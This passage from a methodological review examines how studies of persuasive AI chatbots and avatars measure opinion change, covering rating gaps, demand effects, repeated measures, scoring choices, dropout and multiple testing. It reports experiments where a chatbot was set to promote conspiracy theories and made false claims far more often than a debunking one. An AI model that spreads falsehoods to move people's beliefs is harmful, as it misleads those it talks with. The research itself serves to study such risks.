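People rated the promoting chatbot as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger and more informative, but these higher ratings did not correspond to larger changes of opinion. The average shifts did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, and the debunking one was more than twice as likely to produce a very large shift. The standard version of GPT-4o produced a similar gap in ratings. A pooled analysis of all four experiments shows higher ratings for debunking, but this contradicts the paper's discussion and is probably an error.

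Costello and colleagues suggest that people preferred the promoting chatbot because it confirmed their suspicion that the theory might be true, while the debunking one challenged it. Unfamiliar claims may also have seemed more informative, though many were false. Of the checkable claims that supported each chatbot's side, 26.5 per cent of the promoting chatbot's were false, compared with 11.8 per cent of the debunking one's, but users rated the two as about equally unbiased. Although the promoting chatbot received better ratings, a second conversation that corrected its false claims undid its effect, reducing belief by 19.2 points to below its starting level.

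The fourth experiment found another gap, between what people believed and what they said they would post. Its 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post before and after talking with one of four newer models. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2. Promotion raised the share who would post in favour by at most 8.8 points, even though three of the four models increased belief by 16 to 23 points on the scale. People may be willing to entertain a theory privately but reluctant to risk their reputation on it. Neither questions about belief nor ratings of the arguments would have revealed this difference.

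Ratings and opinion change sometimes rise or fall together. Both fell when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down, which removed about two thirds of its factual claims. Ratings may be a reasonable guide to differences that large but still fail to distinguish two versions of a character that say the same thing.

### Ratings from people who only read the conversation

Some studies ask for ratings from people whom the agent never tried to persuade. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT play a robot that encourages a reluctant patient to attend physiotherapy. The patient gave the same four replies in every dialogue: he was not in the mood, he still did not want to go, his knee hurt, and finally he thought he had the flu. The researchers varied the information they gave the model about itself, the patient and the situation.

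Twenty-seven people read five of these dialogues and rated each of the robot's 25 messages, giving 675 ratings in all. They rated how assertive and how expressive each message was, and how much they agreed with the statement "If I were in this position, I would have been convinced by the robot". With the other quality held constant, a message scored about 0.74 higher on this last item for each standard deviation of assertiveness, and 0.18 higher for each standard deviation of expressiveness.

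The study can show that instructions to be assertive and expressive change how readers perceive a chatbot's messages. It can also identify messages that readers expect to be convincing, which is useful for discarding bad drafts. As Vonschallen and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show whether the messages would have persuaded anyone. The readers were also poor substitutes for the patient, since they were 36 years old on average, all had had physiotherapy, and 26 of the 27 described the experience as positive.

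The strong link with assertiveness also comes partly from the questions. One of the four items on the assertiveness scale is "The message is motivating", which is close to asking whether the message is persuasive. Also, in every dialogue, the robot stopped urging the patient to attend once he mentioned the flu. A reader could hardly call that last message decisive or say it had convinced her to go, so such messages would produce a correlation between the two ratings even if assertiveness persuaded nobody.

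A further problem is that the comparison between kinds of knowledge rests on only five dialogues, each generated once, despite the 675 ratings. Vonschallen and colleagues later generated each dialogue another 100 times. The wording was fairly similar, which makes it less likely that the originals were unusual, but nobody rated the new versions.

People may also imagine reacting more favourably than they really would. Hölbling and colleagues say ratings may overstate persuasion because the questions are hypothetical and people want to give socially acceptable answers. Language models that stand in for human targets can also overstate persuasion. The agent that asked Fan and colleagues' participants for money came from an OpenAI test in which one model tries to get another to pay. GPT-4o succeeded in up to 57 per cent of attempts in that test, but only 11 of the 34 people who had watched the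 video agreed to pay.

### What could explain the gap

Higher ratings without a measured change of opinion have at least four possible explanations. The first three concern why the ratings rose, and the fourth is that opinions also changed but the study did not detect it.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| People like the agent and extend this to its arguments | Other people rate the same arguments from a transcript, without seeing the agent |
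| Smooth delivery makes an argument easier to follow, so it seems better | The same agent delivers the same arguments smoothly or haltingly, and people also answer questions on what they understood |
| People reward arguments for views they already hold | Opinions measured beforehand, and ratings compared among people who started with the same view |
| Opinions moved by less than the scale or the sample could detect | A finer scale, several questions on the same opinion and more participants |

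Liking BEA would produce the halo effect that her gestures seem to have had. If so, people who read her arguments in a transcript should rate both versions equally. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* reports a related pattern for chatbots that offer support. People who said the chatbot had a mind rated its messages as more effective than people who did not (5.1 against 3.9, or 1.09 SD). People were not assigned to these groups, though, so good messages may instead have made the chatbot seem more like a person.

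When a lively character also speaks more smoothly, delivery and liking are hard to separate as explanations for its effects. The two explanations predict different results if researchers vary only the delivery. Smoother delivery could also change opinions by making arguments easier to understand, but the direction would depend on the argument, because a listener who easily follows a weak argument may notice its flaws. A study of delivery therefore needs both strong and weak arguments. If smooth delivery raises the ratings of both but only strong arguments change opinions, the ratings reflect ease of listening.

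Prior agreement cannot explain the gesture result, because the two groups had almost the same average opinion beforehand. It is a more plausible explanation for the conspiracy experiments, where participants had chosen theories that seemed at least partly credible to them. If so, the promoting chatbot's lead in ratings should be largest among people who began above the middle of the belief scale and smaller, or reversed, among those who began below it.

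Studies may have missed a change of opinion because their scales were too insensitive. A shift of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100 corresponds to 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about one person in eight moving up a step. A study with 50 or 60 participants would almost certainly miss it. A larger study with a finer scale would detect the change if this explanation is right, and would produce a precise estimate close to zero if the other explanations are right.

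None of them explains the opposite pattern in the climate trial, where users found the plain avatar and the text chatbot equally credible but the avatar influenced choices more. However, credibility is only one kind of rating.

To test how well ratings predict changes of opinion, researchers would need many arguments and two separate groups of people for each one. The first group would rate the argument. The second would state their opinions before and after hearing it, and a control group would state theirs twice without hearing an argument. Separate groups keep the ratings and the changes of opinion from influencing each other. The researchers would then correlate average ratings with average changes, treating each argument as one observation. If the true correlation is 0.25, they would need about 120 arguments for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and more to allow for error in the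 averages. Kantharaju and colleagues' reversal, by comparison, comes from three arrangements of characters.

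## How the design of a study can create or hide opinion change

Even when researchers ask about opinions directly instead of inferring them from ratings, they can report a change the agent did not cause or miss one it did. Most of these errors skew results in a predictable direction and are fairly easy to correct.

### Answering the same question twice

In the climate trial, people who talked with the text chatbot picked an average of 0.62 more low-packaging products afterward than before. If Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn had tested only this group, they could have concluded that a five-minute typed conversation makes people shop more sustainably. The result would have looked reliable, because even if individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 products, a gain of 0.62 among 95 people would be four times its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.

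But the group that talked with nobody also gained 0.57 products, about 60 per cent of the plain avatar's raw gain of 0.94. These people had answered dozens of questions about plastic, energy and the climate before choosing again, and meeting the same kind of choice a second time may have made its purpose obvious. Repeated testing like this usually inflates an effect. Environmental attitudes rose as well, by 0.27 points out of seven without a conversation and by 0.20 with the chatbot. In a before-and-after comparison alone, the chatbot would have appeared to improve attitudes, although its users gained slightly less than the control group.

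The remedy is a control group, and researchers should report its average change, because participants can keep the same ranking while their opinions shift. In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment on feminism, the control group's two answers had a correlation of .94, which would have been the same if everyone had moved half a point in one direction.

### Guessing what the researchers want

A control group does not remove every demand effect. People who hear arguments for one side can guess which answer would please the researchers, while people who hear no arguments get no such hint. Subtracting the control group's change in opinion from the other group's leaves this difference in the result, which usually makes the arguments seem more persuasive than they were.

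Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tried to produce such effects on purpose. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what they expected to find. In one version of an experiment on news, they told some people that readers would prefer outlets friendly to their own party, and told others the opposite. The quantity of interest was

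demand effect = effect among people who know the hypothesis − effect among people who do not

Mummolo and Peterson found that telling participants a study's hypothesis had almost no effect on the results. These participants were more likely to identify the hypothesis afterwards, but they did not adjust their answers to support it. Mummolo and Peterson then offered a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the effect in an experiment on support for military force by 14 percentage points. It made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics. Some people can evidently produce a demand effect by changing their answers to fit the hypothesis, but few do so without payment.

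This is more reassuring for short online surveys than for conversations with a character. A blog post, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), discusses an objection from a researcher named Sood that demand effects may be absent only because participants pay so little attention. It is harder to be inattentive in a conversation that requires replies. Mummolo and Peterson also limit their argument to surveys that people fill in alone, since in laboratories demand effects come mainly from the researcher's subtle cues. A character with a face and voice could give some of the same cues.

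de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, used a similar method on 11 classic tasks and estimated bounds on demand effects that averaged 0.13 SD. That is modest beside the 0.36 SD of Kalla's overt conversation, but nearly four times the effect of his covert chatbot. Anyone looking for the small contribution of a face should therefore test for demand directly. The researchers could tell a random half of participants that they expect the face to make the agent more persuasive, and tell the rest that they expect the reverse. If the face has the same effect in both halves, guessing probably did not produce it.

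### Whether the first answer fixes the second

Many researchers ask for opinions only after the conversation, because they worry that people who have stated a view will stick to it. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, argued for asking both before and after whenever possible. The gain comes from removing differences between people that existed before the experiment. If *r* is the correlation between first and second answers, then adjusting for the first answer gives

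remaining noise = original noise × √(1 − *r*²)

With a correlation of .7, the noise falls by 29 per cent, so a study needs about half as many participants. At .9, it needs about a fifth as many.

BEA's gesture study compared only the groups' final answers. The published changes and *p* values imply a correlation of roughly .7 between people's first and second answers about marriage, so adjusting for the first answer would have lowered the detectable difference from 0.75 SD to about 0.5 SD with the same number of participants.

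Clifford and colleagues found no sign that asking people's opinions first changes the results, but a larger test found a small effect. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports six experiments, on three samples totalling 13,163 Americans, that randomly varied whether people answered once or twice. Asking twice shrank the effects by an average of 20 per cent (confidence interval 12 to 29 per cent). In the three experiments that compared separate groups, as persuasion trials do, it also cut the standard errors by 31 to 48 per cent.

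Whether researchers should ask for opinions before the conversation as well as after it depends on the size of the study. Suppose that asking first shrinks an effect by 20 per cent and the standard error by 40 per cent. Asking only afterwards then gives the more accurate estimate if the effect is more than four times its standard error. A laboratory study with 56 people will rarely reach that threshold, so its researchers should ask twice. The largest chatbot trials do reach it. If asking first shrinks the effect of a conversation as much as it shrank the effect of Jordan and colleagues' short texts, a published effect of 10 points would have been about 12.5 points without the first question.

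It is not clear why the effects shrink. They may shrink because people want to seem consistent, but many people do not seem to remember what they said before. Among participants whose answer changed, half reported that their view had stayed the same, 39 per cent described the change correctly and 11 per cent thought they had moved the other way. The shrinkage was much larger among people who correctly described their change (or lack of change), which fits a desire for consistency. But the experimental treatment affected who answered correctly, so Jordan and colleagues treat this only as a hint.

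Putting more questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage and, if anything, slightly increased it. Researchers can better guard against it by asking the first question to a random half of participants and checking whether the effect differs between the two groups. They can also ask it weeks earlier, as in the 2026 autocomplete experiments.

### One set of answers, several findings

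Even perfect answers can support opposite conclusions, depending on how researchers summarise them. Suppose that ten users talk with a two-sided agent about marriage. Afterwards, five have moved up one point on the five-point scale and five have moved down one point. The average change, with its sign, is

(5 × 1 + 5 × (−1)) ÷ 10 = 0

If ten users each change their answer by one point, five toward the agent's position and five away from it, the average change is zero. A researcher who reports this average will conclude that the agent had no effect. Another may ignore the direction of the changes and report an average movement of one point, or report that all ten users changed their answer.

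None of these figures takes into account what the users heard. A two-sided agent lets people choose, so suppose that each user heard more arguments from one side than from the other. The researchers can then count a shift as positive if it goes towards the side that dominated that user's conversation. The same ten answers allow several results:

| Statistic | All ten moved towards the side they heard more from | Five moved towards it and five away | All ten moved away from it |
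|---|---|---|---|
| Average change with sign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average change ignoring direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share who moved | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average change towards the arguments heard | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Only the measure in the last row distinguishes a persuasive agent from one that provokes resistance. The average with its sign, which BEA's researchers used, can hide persuasion completely. The measures in the two middle rows can show change where there was no persuasion, because they are never negative and ordinary inconsistency inflates them. If 15 people in a control group of 100 drift up a point and 15 drift down, the average movement regardless of direction is 0.3 points and 30 per cent have "changed their minds", although nobody has heard an argument. About 30 per cent of answers changed in Jordan and colleagues' experiments that compared separate groups, though some of those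 participants had received the persuasive material.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports the proportion of people who adjusted or reversed their position at each turn of a conversation with a language model. That proportion fell towards zero as the conversations went on. It shows when people were still reconsidering, but not their final positions. Many finished by reaffirming their original position.

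Scoring by the arguments heard can also mislead, because users of BEA mostly choose the side they want to hear. Someone who is already coming to favour an idea may ask for more arguments for it, and those arguments would then seem to have caused a shift that was already under way. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning the mixture of arguments, for instance giving half the users 15 for and 5 against, and the other half the reverse.

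Studies of one-sided agents also have to choose how to measure opinion change. A safety report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), uses two measures. The "shift value" is how far an opinion moved in the intended direction, and the success rate is the share of conversations in which it moved that way at all. In an experiment with 8,913 people, the two measures gave broadly similar results. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest success rate (63.1 per cent) and an average shift of 2.36, while Qwen 2.5 had the lowest success rate (41.1 per cent) and the lowest average shift (1.83).

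They separate in the 2026 edition, where Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models. This time the target was another language model, so the figures do not describe people, but they illustrate the statistics well:

| Persuading model | Average shift | Standard deviation of the shifts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 3.64 | 2.97 | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 1.52 | 95.5% |

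Doubao ranked sixth of the ten by average shift and last by success rate, while Qwen3-Max ranked ninth and fourth. Doubao failed more often but moved its target further when it succeeded. The average shift and the spread are more useful for assessing the risk of a few extreme conversions, while the success rate is more useful for assessing small nudges to almost everyone. The success rate counts even the smallest movement as a full success, and neither measure subtracts the movement in a control group. With human participants, a success rate of 41 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how many people would have shifted the same way after a conversation on an unrelated topic.

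### Coarse scales and mild topics

A single question with five possible answers tends to hide effects. The usual explanation is that a user's opinion can move from 2.1 to 2.4 and she will still choose 2. This is a serious problem when measuring one person's change, but less so when measuring a group's average. If people's real opinions are spread evenly along the scale, a shift of 0.3 points will move about three people in ten to the next answer, and the average will rise by about 0.3.

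The larger cost is random error, which several questions on the same opinion can reduce. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If a single question has a reliability of ρ, then the average of *k* comparable questions has a reliability of

*k*ρ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

and the measured effect in SD is the true effect multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Take a true effect of 0.30 SD and questions with a reliability of 0.5. One question would show an effect of 0.21 SD, and six would show 0.28 SD. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 350 people per group with one question and about 200 with six.

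The climate trial used six questions to measure environmental attitudes, but only one to measure willingness to share climate information and one to measure donations. People could answer the donation question only in steps of 20 per cent. The null results on sharing and donations are therefore somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. The British trial in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* followed the better practice of asking for agreement with several statements on each issue.

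Mild topics tend to exaggerate an agent's persuasiveness. They also make opinions harder to measure, because people who have barely considered a question answer it less consistently. This probably explains part of the difference between the implied correlations for marriage (about .7) and feminism (.94), although the feminism question also had a finer scale. A study on a mild topic therefore needs more participants to detect a change of a given size. Including one firmly held opinion in the same experiment would show how well the result applies to such opinions.

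### Testing many outcomes

Chance findings are a problem even for studies with far fewer outcomes than the 63 items in BEA's avatar study. With nine independent outcomes and no real effect, the probability of getting *p* < .05 on at least one is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 per cent.

The simulated Greta Thunberg in the climate trial is a good example. People who talked with it scored 0.22 points higher on environmental attitudes than the control group, with a *p* value of .037. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn had tested nine outcomes in that family, and they corrected for this by limiting the expected share of false discoveries. The method ranks the *p* values from smallest to largest and, roughly speaking, adjusts each one as follows:

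adjusted value = *p* × number of tests ÷ rank

The published figures are consistent with a result that ranked second, since .037 × 9 ÷ 2 is about .167. That is far above .05, so the researchers did not count the result as a finding.

Even so, users of the Thunberg character scored significantly higher on attitudes than users of the chatbot after correction for multiple comparisons (0.27 points, adjusted *p* = .024). However, the chatbot group scored slightly below the control group, and the correction covered only four comparisons. Researchers reporting selectively could therefore say that the Thunberg character improves attitudes, while stricter researchers could say from the same data that it does not. Registering the main outcome, the comparison group and the family of tests in advance prevents researchers from making this choice after seeing the results.

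### People who leave and effects that fade

Dropout can bias a result in either direction. Suppose that 100 people talk with an agent, and half move a point towards its position while half move a point away. The average effect is zero. If 80 per cent of those it persuaded return for a follow-up but only 40 per cent of the others do, the average among those who return is

(40 − 20) ÷ 60 = 0.33 points

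The agent in the climate trial seems to have had a lasting effect, but half the participants did not come back. The researchers gave more weight to those who returned and resembled the dropouts. This can correct for differences the researchers measured, such as age, but not for irritation with the agent unless they asked about it.

The same bias arises within a single session if researchers analyse only people who talked for long enough. In the British trial, participants could collect their fee after two turns, though conversations averaged seven. Those who stayed for all ten turns may have been enjoying themselves or already changing their minds. The safest approach is to ask everyone for their final opinion, including those who left the chat early, and analyse them in the group they were randomly assigned to.

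Most studies have only one session, which avoids losing participants between sessions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes longer follow-ups as rare, and *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) lists the lack of one among its limitations. Answers given right after a session reflect both lasting change and arguments that are still fresh in the mind, so they overstate durable persuasion. Asking again after a month would separate the two, but only if participants had not met the agent again in the meantime, as those in the climate trial had.

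### Four weeks with the same chatbot

Repeated conversations are still worth studying because people who use a chatbot tend to come back to it. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults had a ten-turn conversation with a language model once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) and the same model, which the researchers had chosen at random from four. After each conversation, participants rated on a hundred-point scale how much their opinion had changed, how well their original convictions had held up and how human the model seemed. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a related charity.

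With only one session per person, researchers cannot tell whether someone always gives high ratings or was impressed by that particular conversation. Four sessions let them compare each person's ratings over time. They can also check whether the influence people report fades by the third week as the novelty wears off, and whether that pattern differs between models. The dataset includes all 3,080 conversations, so other researchers can look for what happened in the chat just before a rating jumped.

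The study is much less useful for measuring how far opinions moved. The published procedure has no question about the topic itself before the first conversation and no group that answers the questions without talking to a model. Participants instead estimate their own change, which Jordan and colleagues' results suggest people do badly. If someone reports a change of 40 out of 100 every week for four weeks, her ratings would be the same whether she had moved steadily in one direction, gone back and forth, or described the same change four times.

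The conversations were also unusual because cards on the screen encouraged people to challenge the model, and the model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the user's first message. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 29 per cent remained in the final dataset, which excludes anyone who missed a session. If people who found the model tiresome gave up, the remaining ratings will be too favourable. A study could fix most of these problems by asking for the opinion itself at registration and each week, and by including a group that only answers the questions.

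### When the agent also asks the questions

An embodied agent combines persuasion with an interview when it argues for a position and then asks for the user's opinion, as the counsellor that promoted health care proxies did.

In *Talking surveys*, Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric (2026) tested an avatar as an interviewer. Eighty people in the United Kingdom filled in a questionnaire about their personality or everyday lapses of memory and attention. After selected questions, either a photorealistic avatar with a voice or a text chatbot asked them to say more.

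| | Avatar | Text chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per answer | 29 | 14 |
| Time spent giving the answer (seconds) | 15 | 22 |
| Clarity (0 to 2) | 1.84 | 1.98 |
| Relevance (0 to 2) | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Participants' answers to the avatar were twice as long as answers to the chatbot, and took less time but were a little less clear. They contained more information only because they were longer. Participants spoke to the avatar and typed to the chatbot, so speech alone may explain all of these differences.

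Longer answers can affect the results of any study that scores what people say. If researchers count the arguments in an open answer, a talking avatar could raise the count by getting people to say more, without teaching them any new arguments. Researchers can avoid this by having everyone answer in the same way, for instance by typing into a blank form.

The experiment cannot show whether people rate their opinions differently when an avatar asks for them, because participants gave all their ratings on an ordinary text form. Krajcovic and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people disclosed less on sensitive questions to an animated face than to a voice alone, and a later study that also found people disclose less to faces, whether human or artificial. The likely direction of the error therefore depends on the topic. On recycling, people may give a face the answer that sounds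 responsible, which would look like successful persuasion. On immigration, they may soften an unpopular view, which could look like persuasion if the agent argued against that view and like failure if it argued for it.

The simplest way to keep the character from influencing people's answers is to hide it during the questions, as Deskmate does. To measure this influence, researchers could randomly vary whether the character or a text window presents the arguments and, separately, whether the character or a plain form asks for the opinion. If, among people who received the arguments as text, those asked by the character answer differently from those given the form, the character is affecting what people report, and perhaps also what they think.
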